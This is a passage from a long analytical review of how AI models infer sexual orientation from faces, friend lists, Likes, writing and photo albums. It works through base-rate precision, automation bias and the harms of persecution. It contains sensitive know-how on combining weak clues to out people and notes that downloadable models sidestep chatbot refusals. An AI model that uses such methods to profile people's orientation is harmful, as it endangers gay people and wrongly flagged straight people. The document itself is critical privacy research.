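The theory that gay people have distinctive faces could make it more dangerous to be wrongly flagged as gay, even if the models' accuracy stayed the same. A policeman who knows that a clean-shaven chin and a bright wall in the photo can raise the score has a reason to doubt the flag, but a straight man has no way to rebut it if the policeman thinks the model detects a gay bone structure.

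For a man who hides his orientation, a signal in his facial anatomy would be much worse than one in how he presents himself, because a government could run a model on every passport photograph and nothing short of surgery would protect him. Passport photographs have plain backgrounds and neutral expressions, so they leave out much of what the dating-site models may have relied on. The published AUCs also come from photographs of gay men who wanted other men to notice them, so they probably overstate how easily a model would expose a man who hides.

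A gay man who is careful about his clothes still isn't entirely safe, because he may never think about the lighting in his photographs. Dawei Wang's results suggest that blurring or covering his face before he posts a picture may not remove the whole signal. Accuracy from a blurred picture is low, but models do better with several photographs of the same person, and many people have posted hundreds.

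On the sorting account, a firm that scores the faces of passers-by does wrong whatever signal it uses. But people face more pressure to change how they look if the signal is in their presentation than if it is in the shape of their jaw, which they can do little about. Dawei Wang thinks individuals could reliably protect themselves only by posting fewer photographs, and that this is too great a loss of free expression to ask of them. Wang thinks companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people instead, but that offers little protection to people whose government is doing the scoring.

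## What models can tell from writing, photo collections and social ties

Researchers were guessing sexual orientation from data such as social network friend lists and forum comments a decade before Yilun Wang and Kosinski published their study of faces. A man who has never posted a photograph of himself may still have left this kind of data online.

### Friends and Likes

In 2007 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, wrote a program that guessed from a man's Facebook friends whether he was gay. It was a project for a class on internet law and ethics, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Too much information’*. Their summary, which the website FlowingData reprints, describes 4,080 profiles from the MIT network. The larger the share of a man's friends who openly called themselves gay men, the more likely he was to be gay. On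 average, gay men had around seven times as many gay friends as straight men.

The students trained the program on 1,544 men who said they were straight, 33 who said they were gay and 21 who said they were bisexual, according to the blog post *ネットの友だちを見れば誰がゲイか分かる* (2009). They then ran it on 947 people who had not stated their orientation, ten of whom they privately knew to be gay men. The program flagged all ten as gay, but it did not accurately identify lesbians or bisexual people.

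Identifying all ten men is weaker evidence than it seems. A program that flagged half of the 947 could also have caught all ten. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* points out that the students could not check all of their program's guesses. With only ten men, the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. The students also knew that these ten were gay, so the men may have been more open, and had more gay friends, than a man who has told nobody.

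The teenagers who killed Anthony Collao seem to have wrongly assumed he was gay because he had been at a gay couple's party. A program that counts gay friends would probably make the same mistake by giving a high score to a straight man with a similar social life.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used Facebook "Likes" instead of friends. The 58,466 American volunteers in their data had an average of 170 Likes each. They condensed each person's Likes to a few dozen numbers and fitted a logistic regression, as later studies did with faces. The AUC was 0.88 for men and 0.75 for women. The abstract reports that the model distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", but an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that it would label 88% of men correctly.

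Fewer than 5% of the gay users had Liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied mostly on popular things that gay people Liked somewhat more often, such as Britney Spears and the television series *Desperate Housewives*. Weak signs like these can add up. If 4% of men are gay, the odds that a given man is gay are 1 to 24. If he Likes something that is three times as common among gay men as among straight men, the odds become 1 to 8. A second clue of the same strength makes them 3 to 8, and a third makes them 9 to 8, slightly better than even. This assumes the clues are independent. People who Like one musical tend to Like others, so three musicals count for much less than three unrelated clues.

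The labels came from the "Interested in" field on Facebook profiles. Users interested only in their own sex, 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women, counted as gay. Users interested in the opposite sex counted as straight, which, read literally, includes bisexual people. A closeted man may well have written "women". If the model then gave him a high score for being gay, that correct guess would have counted as an error.

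Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or even life, "even if incorrect". They gave the example of an American retailer that predicted pregnancies from customers' shopping and sent matching offers. In some cultures, vouchers for maternity clothes could have tragic results for an unmarried woman by revealing her pregnancy to her family or wrongly suggesting one. This warning is close to the perception account, whereas Kosinski's later defence of the study of faces fits the exposure account better.

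Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies that inferred personal traits from online data. Of these, 241 covered gender and only seven covered sexual orientation. None of the seven used writing. Three used data about other people and reached AUCs of around 0.80. Two used Likes, one used the places where people checked in, and one was the study of faces.

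Two of the seven papers examined what members' profiles on Friendster, a social network that has since closed, revealed about people who had never joined. The more members there were and the more they disclosed, the easier it became to infer a non-member's sexual orientation. A gay man therefore can't fully protect himself by staying off a network that his friends use.

### How a language model combines small clues

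Jernigan and Mistree had to collect labelled examples before their program could make predictions. A language model can draw on what it learned in training, so its user needs only a person's posts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) started the current research on this ability.

"Beyond Memorization", a 2023 paper on what language models can infer from text, gives the example of a person who complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn" and about the price of "34d", and who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The person never mentions a city, sex or age, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990. A reader who knows all three facts can guess that the writer is a woman in her late forties who lives in Melbourne. Few people know all three, and hardly anyone would read a stranger's entire comment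 history looking for such clues.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users. They asked the models to infer age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status, but not sexual orientation. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

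The researchers treated their own conclusions from reading the comments as the correct answers, and no user had confirmed them. They also scored only the traits they felt quite certain about, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers (520 people times eight traits), or about a quarter. The 85.5% therefore measures how often the model finds clues that a careful reader can also find, not how often people leave such clues.

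Deleting the obvious clues gave only partial protection. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 85% to 44% on the traits that were easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, which depended on indirect hints. A gay man who removes every mention of his boyfriend from his old posts may leave subtler signs behind, though nobody has tested this for sexual orientation.

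### Recent studies, and the traits they leave out

Later systems divide the work among several copies of a language model. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collected an average of 86 personal details about each of 250 Reddit users. In a separate test on Twitter posts with names and places masked, the system still got 89% to 91% of details right when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-4 took about 30 seconds to profile a person, compared with about an hour for a human.

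*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) covers a trait that people do sometimes hide. Two language models guessed the politics of Reddit and Debate.org users. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined the guesses from many of a user's posts and gave more weight to the confident ones. As in the odds calculation, combining evidence makes a long comment history more revealing than any single comment.

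None of these studies reports how accurately models infer sexual orientation from writing. The table shows what the main studies tested on real people, along with *GraphProfiler* (September 2026).

| Study and data | People | Traits | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, Reddit | 520 | Eight, including age, income and relationship status | Researchers' reading of the posts |
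| Du and colleagues, Reddit | 250 | Whatever personal details the system found | Researchers' check of 1,000 details |
| Du and colleagues, Twitter | 220 | Whatever personal details the system found | Public information, with GPT-4 as judge for celebrities |
| *GraphProfiler*, Reddit | 208 | Age and sex | Tags that users attached to their own names |

*GraphProfiler* also covers all eight traits, but only for invented users. Its real Reddit comments came from the same collection as those in which Agarwalla and Sayer looked for signs of gender, age, country and personality. Gender was easiest for their classifiers to identify, and personality was hardest.

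A model's high accuracy on age or location is weak evidence that it can infer sexual orientation. Most people mention clues to their age and location, such as exams or the weather, but many gay people never write anything online related to their sexuality. People also seldom try to hide their home town, whereas a closeted man may have spent years learning what not to say. And because most people are straight, a model that always answered "straight" would be more accurate than GPT-4 was on most of the traits Staab and colleagues tested.

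The best figure so far for inferring sexual orientation with a language model is 82.9%, which Staufer and Morehouse got from people's names. That result is weak for the same reason. The best evidence from data other than photographs still comes from Likes and friendships, and it is more than a decade old.

### Photo albums and videos

A photo album can show much more than a cropped face, such as the same companion on every holiday. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models can infer from ten photographs of each of 251 volunteers. The volunteers supplied the correct answers for 12 traits, which included age, income, health and personality type but not sexual orientation. The system beat human judges by 15% on abstract traits such as personality. It took about three and a half minutes per person, while a human took eleven and a half.

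The test probably overstates how well the system would work on ordinary photo albums, because the researchers had asked the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their traits. Some volunteers also replaced their own pictures with similar ones from the internet to protect their privacy.

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 508 everyday videos by 58 people in China. Models again guessed traits such as gender and income more accurately than human judges. Zhang and colleagues mention sexual orientation as something models might infer from such material, but don't report testing it.

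Their most useful finding is that, for some traits, the reasons models gave had little to do with what had influenced their guesses. The models often cited common objects such as mobile phones, which made their guesses worse. A policeman who asks a model why it flagged a man as gay may therefore get a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with the result.

### What chatbots refuse and what they store

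In 2023 Staab and colleagues also counted how often the models refused to profile Reddit users. Meta's and OpenAI's models never refused, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals were on comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so privacy may not have been the reason.

Those models are long out of date, and the researchers had not asked about sexual orientation. More recent evidence is indirect. Du and colleagues got full profiles from GPT-5, so it can't have refused often, but the vision-language models in Datta and colleagues' experiment usually refused to say whether a face was gay or straight. Neither result settles whether a chatbot would refuse to infer a stranger's sexual orientation from their posts. Refusals also matter less when people can run a model themselves. Llama-3, which anyone can download, was only a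 few percentage points less accurate than GPT-4 on the Twitter posts.

Chatbots can also guess things about their users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, the facts a chatbot extracts from earlier conversations and keeps, from inference, the conclusions it draws that the user never stated. If a man asks for help planning an anniversary dinner with Daniel, the anniversary date could be stored as a memory, while his being gay would be an inference. ChatGPT lets users read and delete its saved memories, but users rarely see what else a chatbot has concluded or could conclude about them.

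Monteiro and colleagues ran their own software on chat histories that ChatGPT users had exported. Their results show what a model can infer from such histories, but not whether OpenAI stores those inferences.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the policies of ten major social platforms and found that half explicitly use people's posts as material for language models to draw on. In some cases, a platform's built-in AI assistant kept showing personal details after users had deleted the original posts. An assistant may therefore still reveal the sexual orientation of someone who came out online and later deleted the post. The researchers reported these problems to the platforms, but only one indicated that it intended to fix them.

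### How people react to being guessed about

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. On average, the users were more curious than upset, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some inferences seemed wrong or distorted, while others were right but concerned things the person wanted to keep private. The users were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's maker having the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps having them.

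Chen and colleagues found a much angrier reaction when strangers did the looking. They analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students without permission. Most of the relevant comments expressed concern, and many people felt violated or helpless. Much of the information, such as names and schools, was already public, but people were upset that software had put it together.

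The contrast fits Rubel's view that privacy depends on who learns something as well as what they learn. But neither study was about sexual orientation, and 18 people who volunteered their chat histories to researchers are probably more relaxed about privacy than most. A gay user in a country that imprisons gay men would have more reason to worry about who could demand the data.

People are also bad at predicting what a model can infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight traits a model could work out from each. They did only slightly better than chance, and nearly half were concerned once they learned the answer. They then tried to rewrite the text so that the model could no longer guess the trait, and succeeded only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was the most common method and the least effective. Making the text vaguer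 worked better, and ChatGPT's rewrites worked better than the participants' rewrites. The eight traits did not include sexual orientation, and a closeted person may be more careful than someone hiding their age, but care only helps with the clues that a writer notices.

### How writing and friendships differ from a face

Models probably detect mostly presentation in dating photographs, such as lighting, glasses and beards. A man's posts can contain more direct evidence, such as a mention of his husband, a first date with another man, or a quarrel with his parents about dating men. His list of friends may include his boyfriend. Because this evidence concerns what he does and whom he loves, a guess based on it can be much more accurate than one based on his jaw.

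Some of what a man writes reveals only his taste. A straight man can like Britney Spears, just as he can wear a baseball cap. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found that language models express negative stereotypes of these groups when answering survey questions and write stereotyped characters in creative text. A model that flags a man as gay because he writes about musicals and skincare may only be repeating a stereotype.

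A model may even guess without having read any posts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes models that looked up social media accounts and guessed their owners' gender and politics. The models were about as accurate on suspended accounts as on active ones, which suggests that they sometimes relied on usernames or pictures. Someone who asked such a model about a classmate might think its guess came from his posts when it was based only on his name.

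Unlike a score from a face, a guess from writing can be easy to check, because anyone can ask to see the passage behind it. A passage like "my boyfriend and I moved in together" makes the guess nearly as good as the man's own word, unless he was joking or writing fiction, but a passage about hairdressing is very weak evidence. An honest official would drop a case based on hairdressing, so straight men might be safer with a model that reads posts than with one that reads faces. A gay man would be in more danger, because a policeman or blackmailer could confront him with a quotation, and this makes writing the worse source on the exposure account.

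Writing may also reveal the orientation of closeted men, whom the studies of faces and Likes largely missed. A man who hides his orientation at home and at work may still write candidly about his boyfriend on an anonymous forum. A model reading that forum would find it harder to identify him than to infer his orientation.

Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, which ranks what pictures give away. A recognisable face is in the most serious category because it identifies a person by itself. Sexual orientation is in the next category because it doesn't identify anyone but can do serious harm once someone connects it to a named person. A photograph that a model flags for sexual orientation often shows the person's face as well, unlike a flagged pseudonym.

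Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who shared more sensitive details tended to share fewer identifying ones, and vice versa, so many people seem to understand the risk. But when they compared the ten users who had revealed the most identifying details with profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, each user matched fewer than five profiles. One matched a single person on location, occupation, education and gender alone. A closeted man who posts anonymously may therefore be at more risk from mentioning his job than from writing about his boyfriend.

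## How probability and scale change the comparison

A street attacker guesses about the few people he notices, while a model can be run on a whole country. Because nearly everyone is straight, even a small error rate means that very many straight people are wrongly flagged as gay. The danger from these errors depends on how many people the model's users can reach and how much they trust its results.

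### Why most flags are wrong when a model searches everyone

Let π be the base rate, s the share of gay people whom the model flags, and f the share of straight people whom it flags. In a population of N people, the model flags πsN gay people and (1 − π)fN straight ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision. N cancels out, which leaves the formula that Gelman and colleagues used, in a slightly different form:

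p = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

An imaginary country has 10 million people, of whom 300,000 (3%) are gay and 9.7 million are straight. The government runs a model on everyone and can choose a loose or strict threshold.

| Threshold | s | f | Gay people flagged | Straight people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.2 | 240,000 | 1,940,000 | 11% |
| Strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 90,000 | 97,000 | 48% |

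The loose threshold flags most of the gay people, but also about eight straight people for each gay person it flags. Nearly half of the people flagged by the strict threshold are gay, but it misses 210,000 gay people.

Straight people in this country outnumber gay people by about 32 to 1, so most flags are wrong unless the model is more than about 32 times as likely to flag a gay person as a straight one. It is four times as likely at the loose threshold and 30 times as likely at the strict one, so most flags are wrong at both.

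Both rows also assume a better model than the evidence on faces supports. If gay and straight people's scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, the rows correspond to an AUC of about 0.9. The replications suggest an AUC closer to 0.7 for a man's dating photographs. A model with an AUC of 0.7, with its threshold set to flag 1% of straight people, would find only about 17,000 of the 300,000 gay people. It would also flag 97,000 straight people, so about 15% of the people it flagged would be gay.

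The size of the country doesn't affect precision because N cancels out. At the strict threshold, a village of 1,000 would have about nine correct flags and ten wrong ones. Nationally, the same error rate would put 97,000 wrongly flagged people at risk, more than any gang could by mistake.

Precision depends on which people the model searches. If 30% of the guests at a party are gay, 63% of the flags at the loose threshold are correct. Flags are therefore more reliable among people who already attract suspicion than in a search of everyone.

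In their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang compare the problem to a test for a rare disease. If 1% of people have the disease and the test is 99% accurate, about half of those who test positive are healthy. But the disease is still 50 times as common among them as in the general population. Similarly, the strict threshold gives the government a list on which most people are not gay, but gay people are 16 times as common as in the country as a whole.

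### Why the highest scores can be mostly right

A persecutor who wants only a few victims can ignore the threshold and start with the highest scores. Kosinski and Wang illustrate this with a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a model with an AUC of 0.91, about what they reported for men with five photographs each. About seven of 100 randomly chosen men would be gay. The 100 men with the highest scores included 47 gay men, the top 30 included 23, and the top ten included nine.

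These figures are plausible for a model with that AUC, since scores that followed bell curves would give almost the same results (about 44 of the top 100 and nine of the top ten). But the assumptions behind them are generous. Dawei Wang's replication reached an AUC of 0.80 for men with five photographs, and many estimates of the share of men who are gay are below 7%. The next table keeps the group of 1,000 men but changes the AUC and the share who are gay. The first row gives Kosinski and Wang's figures, and the others are approximate calculations from bell curves.

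| AUC | Base rate | Gay men in the top 10 | Gay men in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 7% | 9 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 7% | 6 | 28 |
| 0.80 | 3% | 3 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 1 or 2 | 8 or 9 |

With a weaker model and fewer gay men, most of the top ten out of 1,000 are straight. But a larger population can make up for a weaker model, because a smaller fraction can be selected. The top 1,000 out of 10 million are the top 0.01%, rather than the top 1%, and very high scores are much rarer among straight men than among gay men. On the same assumptions, with an AUC of 0.80 and a base rate of 3%, about 700 of those 1,000 would be gay.

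That last figure is uncertain because it assumes the bell curve holds for the most extreme scores, which in practice may come from odd photographs or faulty data. If the curve does hold, a government that can search everybody but wants only 1,000 arrests doesn't need a very good model, although about 300 straight people would still be on its list.

### Who gets hurt when an attacker can reach only some people

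The perception account and the exposure account disagree about whether accuracy matters, and a simple model shows when each is right. It is an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose everyone who is attacked because of a flag suffers harm A, such as a beating or a night in a cell. A gay person suffers a further harm E because the flag is true, for example when police find his boyfriend's messages. If attackers act on n flags with precision p, the total harm is

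n × (A + pE)

Suppose attackers hurt everyone the model flags, and a much better model flags 1% of straight people instead of 20% but still flags 80% of gay people. With the better model, attackers in the imaginary country would hurt 1,843,000 fewer straight people but the same number of gay people.

Most attackers can't reach everyone. If police have time and cells for only K people, and the model flags more than that, the total harm is K(A + pE). A more accurate model doesn't change K, but it raises the share of prisoners who are gay. Replacing a straight prisoner with a gay one adds E, so greater accuracy raises the total whenever exposure does extra harm. If E is zero, the total stays the same, as the perception account predicts.

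The result changes if police are looking for a fixed number of gay people and release the straight people they question. To find K gay people, they have to bring in K/p people, so the total harm is (K/p)A + KE. Greater accuracy then lowers the total because police bring in fewer straight people. The table compares the two models, with K set at 10,000 and police picking at random from the flagged people.

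| What the police do | Model with 11% precision | Model with 71% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest everyone flagged | 240,000 gay, 1,940,000 straight | 240,000 gay, 97,000 straight |
| Arrest 10,000 people | 1,100 gay, 8,900 straight | 7,100 gay, 2,900 straight |
| Continue until they find 10,000 gay people | 10,000 gay, 81,000 straight | 10,000 gay, 4,000 straight |

The better model does not help gay people in any of these cases, and in the second it leads to the arrest of 6,000 more of them.

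The weakest assumption is that K stays fixed when the model improves. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied a similar problem for email fraud in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). He points out that false positives hurt fraudsters too, because they waste time on everyone who replies but never pays. The rarer the viable victims, the smaller the share of them that a fraudster can profitably attack. Herley argues that scammers tell an absurd story because it puts off everyone but the most gullible, who are the only people worth their time.

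A blackmailer looking for closeted men has the same difficulty. If threatening a stranger costs him a tenth of what a successful threat earns, he needs to be right more than 10% of the time to profit. He loses money on random strangers, of whom 3% are gay, but makes a small profit from a list with 11% precision and a large one from a list with 48%. A better model could lead him to threaten more people, and the total harm would then rise faster than the formula suggests.

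Other persecutors care less about precision. A gang that enjoys beating people up loses nothing by beating a straight man, but time and the risk of arrest limit how many people it can attack. Software can remove that limit. A government that links the flags to its passport system can refuse passports to all 2.18 million people flagged at the loose threshold with little more effort than refusing ten. For punishments like that, the formula for attacking everyone applies, and the weaker model does by far the most harm.

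### How far people defer to a score

A model gives a probability that someone is gay, while a man shouting a slur from a car window seems to have no doubt. Someone who sees a score of 0.6 could reasonably decide to do nothing. But the difference disappears if people treat any flag as a fact. Experiments on how people use advice from machines give some idea of how often they do.

The closest experiment is about accusing strangers of lying (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, 2024). The researchers asked 986 people to each write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They trained a language model on the statements to identify the lies, and it was right 67% of the time. Then 2,040 other people each judged a single statement. These judges knew that half the statements were lies, that they would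 earn a bonus for a correct answer, and that an accusation could cost the writer money.

Without the algorithm, 19% accused the writer of lying. In a second group, everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, and 40% of those who saw "lie" accused the writer. A third group could pay five pence to see the verdict, and about one in three did. Of these buyers, 85% of those who saw "lie" accused the writer.

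The buyers accused mainly because they saw the verdict. To check whether they were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let a fourth group ask for the verdict and then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% of those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A classmate who asks a chatbot whether someone is gay is like the buyers, because he sought an answer. A policeman who receives a list he never asked for is more like the people who saw the verdict automatically, most of whom ignored an accusation. However, the 85% comes from only about 100 people, and calling a stranger a liar in an online study is very different from hurting him.

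The base rate was also unusually favourable, since half the statements were lies. The algorithm caught 81% of the lies but wrongly flagged 47% of the true statements. If only 3% of the statements had been lies, about one in 20 of its accusations would have been right. Someone who learned to trust the algorithm in the experiment and then used it on the public would not notice that its accusations had become much less reliable.

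Evidence from the military suggests the opposite. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

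Counting all trials in the comparison, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 9% and the cadets in 3.9%. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. Both groups ignored correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials.

The cadets also paid attention to how reliable the advice was, changing their answer in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they heard it was still in testing. The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Training may therefore help people treat a score as a matter of degree, but the cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, so they needed advice less. The public had taken part in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people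 had used AI.

Much of the gap between the two experiments probably comes from whether participants could check the advice. In the trials that Kahn and colleagues used to measure deference, they could do so by looking at the aircraft. Participants judging statements about weekend plans had no such check, and those who judged without the algorithm were right only 46% of the time. Sexual orientation is closer to the second case, because a policeman can't verify an algorithm's flag by studying the man's face.

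A wider review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), also suggests that people defer less to a machine when they know the subject. It counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. That is somewhat reassuring for medicine, but not for inferring sexual orientation, because nobody is an expert at telling from a photograph who is gay.

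Checking a flag also takes work. An official can immediately accept a flag that a man is gay, but might need weeks to disprove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

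Institutions can also order their staff to defer to software. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, the agency told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The app had given two different wrong names for one detained woman in Oregon.

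Mobile Fortify matches faces to names and doesn't infer hidden traits, so the case isn't evidence of how well models detect gay people. But it is a harder test of an institution's caution, because a birth certificate is good evidence against a wrong match, while a straight man has no document that proves he is straight. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that military rules requiring too much trust in an algorithm could do harm even if no individual soldier is prone to automation bias.

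People's suspicions vary in certainty, as an AI's scores do. The driver who shouted at the Sucuzhañay brothers may have been only fairly sure that they were a couple. A score puts a number on the uncertainty, but how much that restrains users depends on whether they see the number, understand the base rate and care about being wrong.

### The same mistake in many places

One gang may take a man for gay when another would not, because their members judge people differently. If police, employers and landlords all use the same model, they will all repeat its mistake about him. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes this worry for AI in general. Its main example is job applicants whom every employer rejects, and it argues that such people matter even when a system's high overall accuracy hides them.

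Using several different models might not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

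Shared mistakes matter to anyone who asks a second model for confirmation. Suppose two models each flag 30% of gay people and 1% of straight people, as the strict threshold does in the imaginary country. If their errors were unrelated, both would flag 27,000 gay people and only 970 straight ones, so 97% of the double flags would be right. If they always flagged the same people, only 48% would be right, the same as with one model. A policeman who wrongly assumed the models were independent could be almost certain that a man was gay when he was about as likely to be straight. The study covered exam questions and résumés, and it is unknown how far models share mistakes about sexual orientation.

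Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people exaggerate the danger of everyone using one algorithm. In their example of a job market with 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or each use a different one. Sharing an algorithm only changes who those ten are. It leaves more people without a job only if each firm hires everybody above a fixed score, because there are then fewer jobs.

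The same distinction applies to persecution. If ten police forces can each arrest 1,000 people, they make 10,000 arrests whether or not they share a model. A shared model affects whom they arrest, and may lead several forces to arrest the same people.

If the forces arrest everyone above a fixed threshold, using several different models makes things worse. One shared model at the strict threshold would flag 97,000 straight people. Ten models with unrelated errors would each flag 1% of straight people, and about 927,000 would be flagged at least once. An applicant benefits when firms disagree because he needs only one to accept him, but a man who can be imprisoned on a single flag is safer when the models give the same results, unless they all flag him.

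Street attackers share mistakes as well. When Cox and Devine asked students about a man who wears tight clothing, four in five thought of "gay", so most strangers in the same culture would probably misjudge a man who dresses that way but isn't gay. He can at least change his clothes or move to a city where people interpret them differently, whereas a man whom a widely used model misjudges may not know what to change.

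Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to find and remove when decisions depend on one algorithm. This helps when regulators or journalists can examine the algorithm, but a police force that wants to arrest gay people is unlikely to let them.

### When the guesser and the attacker are different

In a street attack, the same person usually guesses the victim's orientation and carries out the violence. With a model, a company may build the software, a ministry may run it and a local policeman may knock on the door. Each can then blame somebody else, since the company can say it only produced a probability, the ministry that it only passed on a list, and the policeman that he only followed it.

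The lie-detection experiment partly supports this concern. Its researchers suggest that people may have accused so readily because the algorithm let them shift responsibility. But participants who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to ask for the algorithm's verdict. Those who thought the algorithm was better than they were at detecting lies were more likely to ask, so some of them wanted to be right and weren't just looking for an excuse. In Cox and Devine's shock experiment, some students were harsher when they could deny knowing that a man was gay, which is a further reason to worry.

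Gossip also separates the guesser from the attacker. A neighbour can start a rumour and leave the violence to someone else, and police have long relied on informers. But informers have to know something about the man they report and may have to face him afterwards, while a model's developer has probably never heard of him.

One advantage of separating the guess from the attack is that a company can make its chatbot refuse to guess, and a law can punish the company if it doesn't. Nobody can stop a gang from forming an opinion about a passer-by. However, an attacker can still run his own model.

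### Flags that stay on file

A street attacker's guess usually goes no further than the people who were there. A flag in a database can outlast the official who requested it, and other agencies can copy it. It can also become more dangerous over time, for example if a new government makes homosexuality a crime.

Storing the scores as well as the flags in a database adds a further risk. In the imaginary country, a cautious minister might set the strict threshold and put 187,000 people under suspicion. A successor could switch to the loose threshold and have a list of 2.18 million people the same afternoon, without new photographs or a new model.

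Keeping the photographs has a similar effect, because officials can run a later model on them. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that Mobile Fortify lets agents photograph anybody, citizen or not, and that the government keeps the pictures whether or not they match anyone. The agency collects them to check immigration status, but nothing in the pictures would prevent a later official from using them for something else.

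Police forces kept card files on suspected homosexuals long before they had computers, and reputations last too. People in a small town may repeat a rumour about a man for the rest of his life, and no court can order them to forget it, whereas an agency can delete a record if a court or a new government tells it to. But he usually knows when his neighbours are talking about him, and he may never find out about the record.

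### People whom nobody would have suspected

Strangers on the street usually ignore gay men who pass as straight, as well as most straight men. A model that scores everybody can flag men from both groups, and it is likely to flag more straight men than gay men.

The share of victims who are straight could be much larger than in present violence. About 12% of the victims of anti-gay violence are not LGBT, according to a very uncertain estimate from the American crime survey. If attackers in the imaginary country picked victims at random from the model's list, 52% of the victims would be straight at the strict threshold and 89% at the loose one. Present-day attackers are right more often partly because many know the victim, while the model has only strangers' photographs.

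But attackers might not pick victims at random. A gang that gets a man's name from a model will probably look at him before hitting him, and may leave him alone if he doesn't match its idea of a gay man. The victims would then be much like those attacked without the model, which would mainly help the gang find them. Police who work from files may arrest a man without first seeing him, so they may lack even this crude check.

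A gang that trusts the model over its own impressions would attack a man the model labels gay even if he seems straight to them. A deep voice or a girlfriend would then stop protecting both closeted men and straight men the model mislabels, though only the closeted men would have relied on these signs deliberately.

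## How gay people are found and targeted now

Police forces and blackmailers already find gay people without a model that infers sexual orientation. They pose as dates, search phones, torture detainees for names and raid bars. A model would add to these methods only if it found people they miss, or found the same people with fewer resources.

### Fake dates and phone searches

Human Rights Watch's *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023) covers Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia. The organisation interviewed 90 LGBT people about their experiences between 2017 and 2022, as well as 30 lawyers, activists and other experts.

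In 20 documented cases, security forces in Egypt, Iraq or Jordan entrapped someone through Facebook or Grindr, a gay dating app. They arrested 16 of the 20. A 27-year-old Egyptian learned at the police station that the man he had met on Grindr was an officer. He said police beat him until he signed papers admitting to "debauchery", a charge Egypt uses against gay men because it has no law that names same-sex acts.

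Courts sentenced all 16 to between one month and two years in prison. Appeal courts overturned 14 of the convictions and shortened the other two sentences. By then the 16 had spent between four days and three months in pretrial detention.

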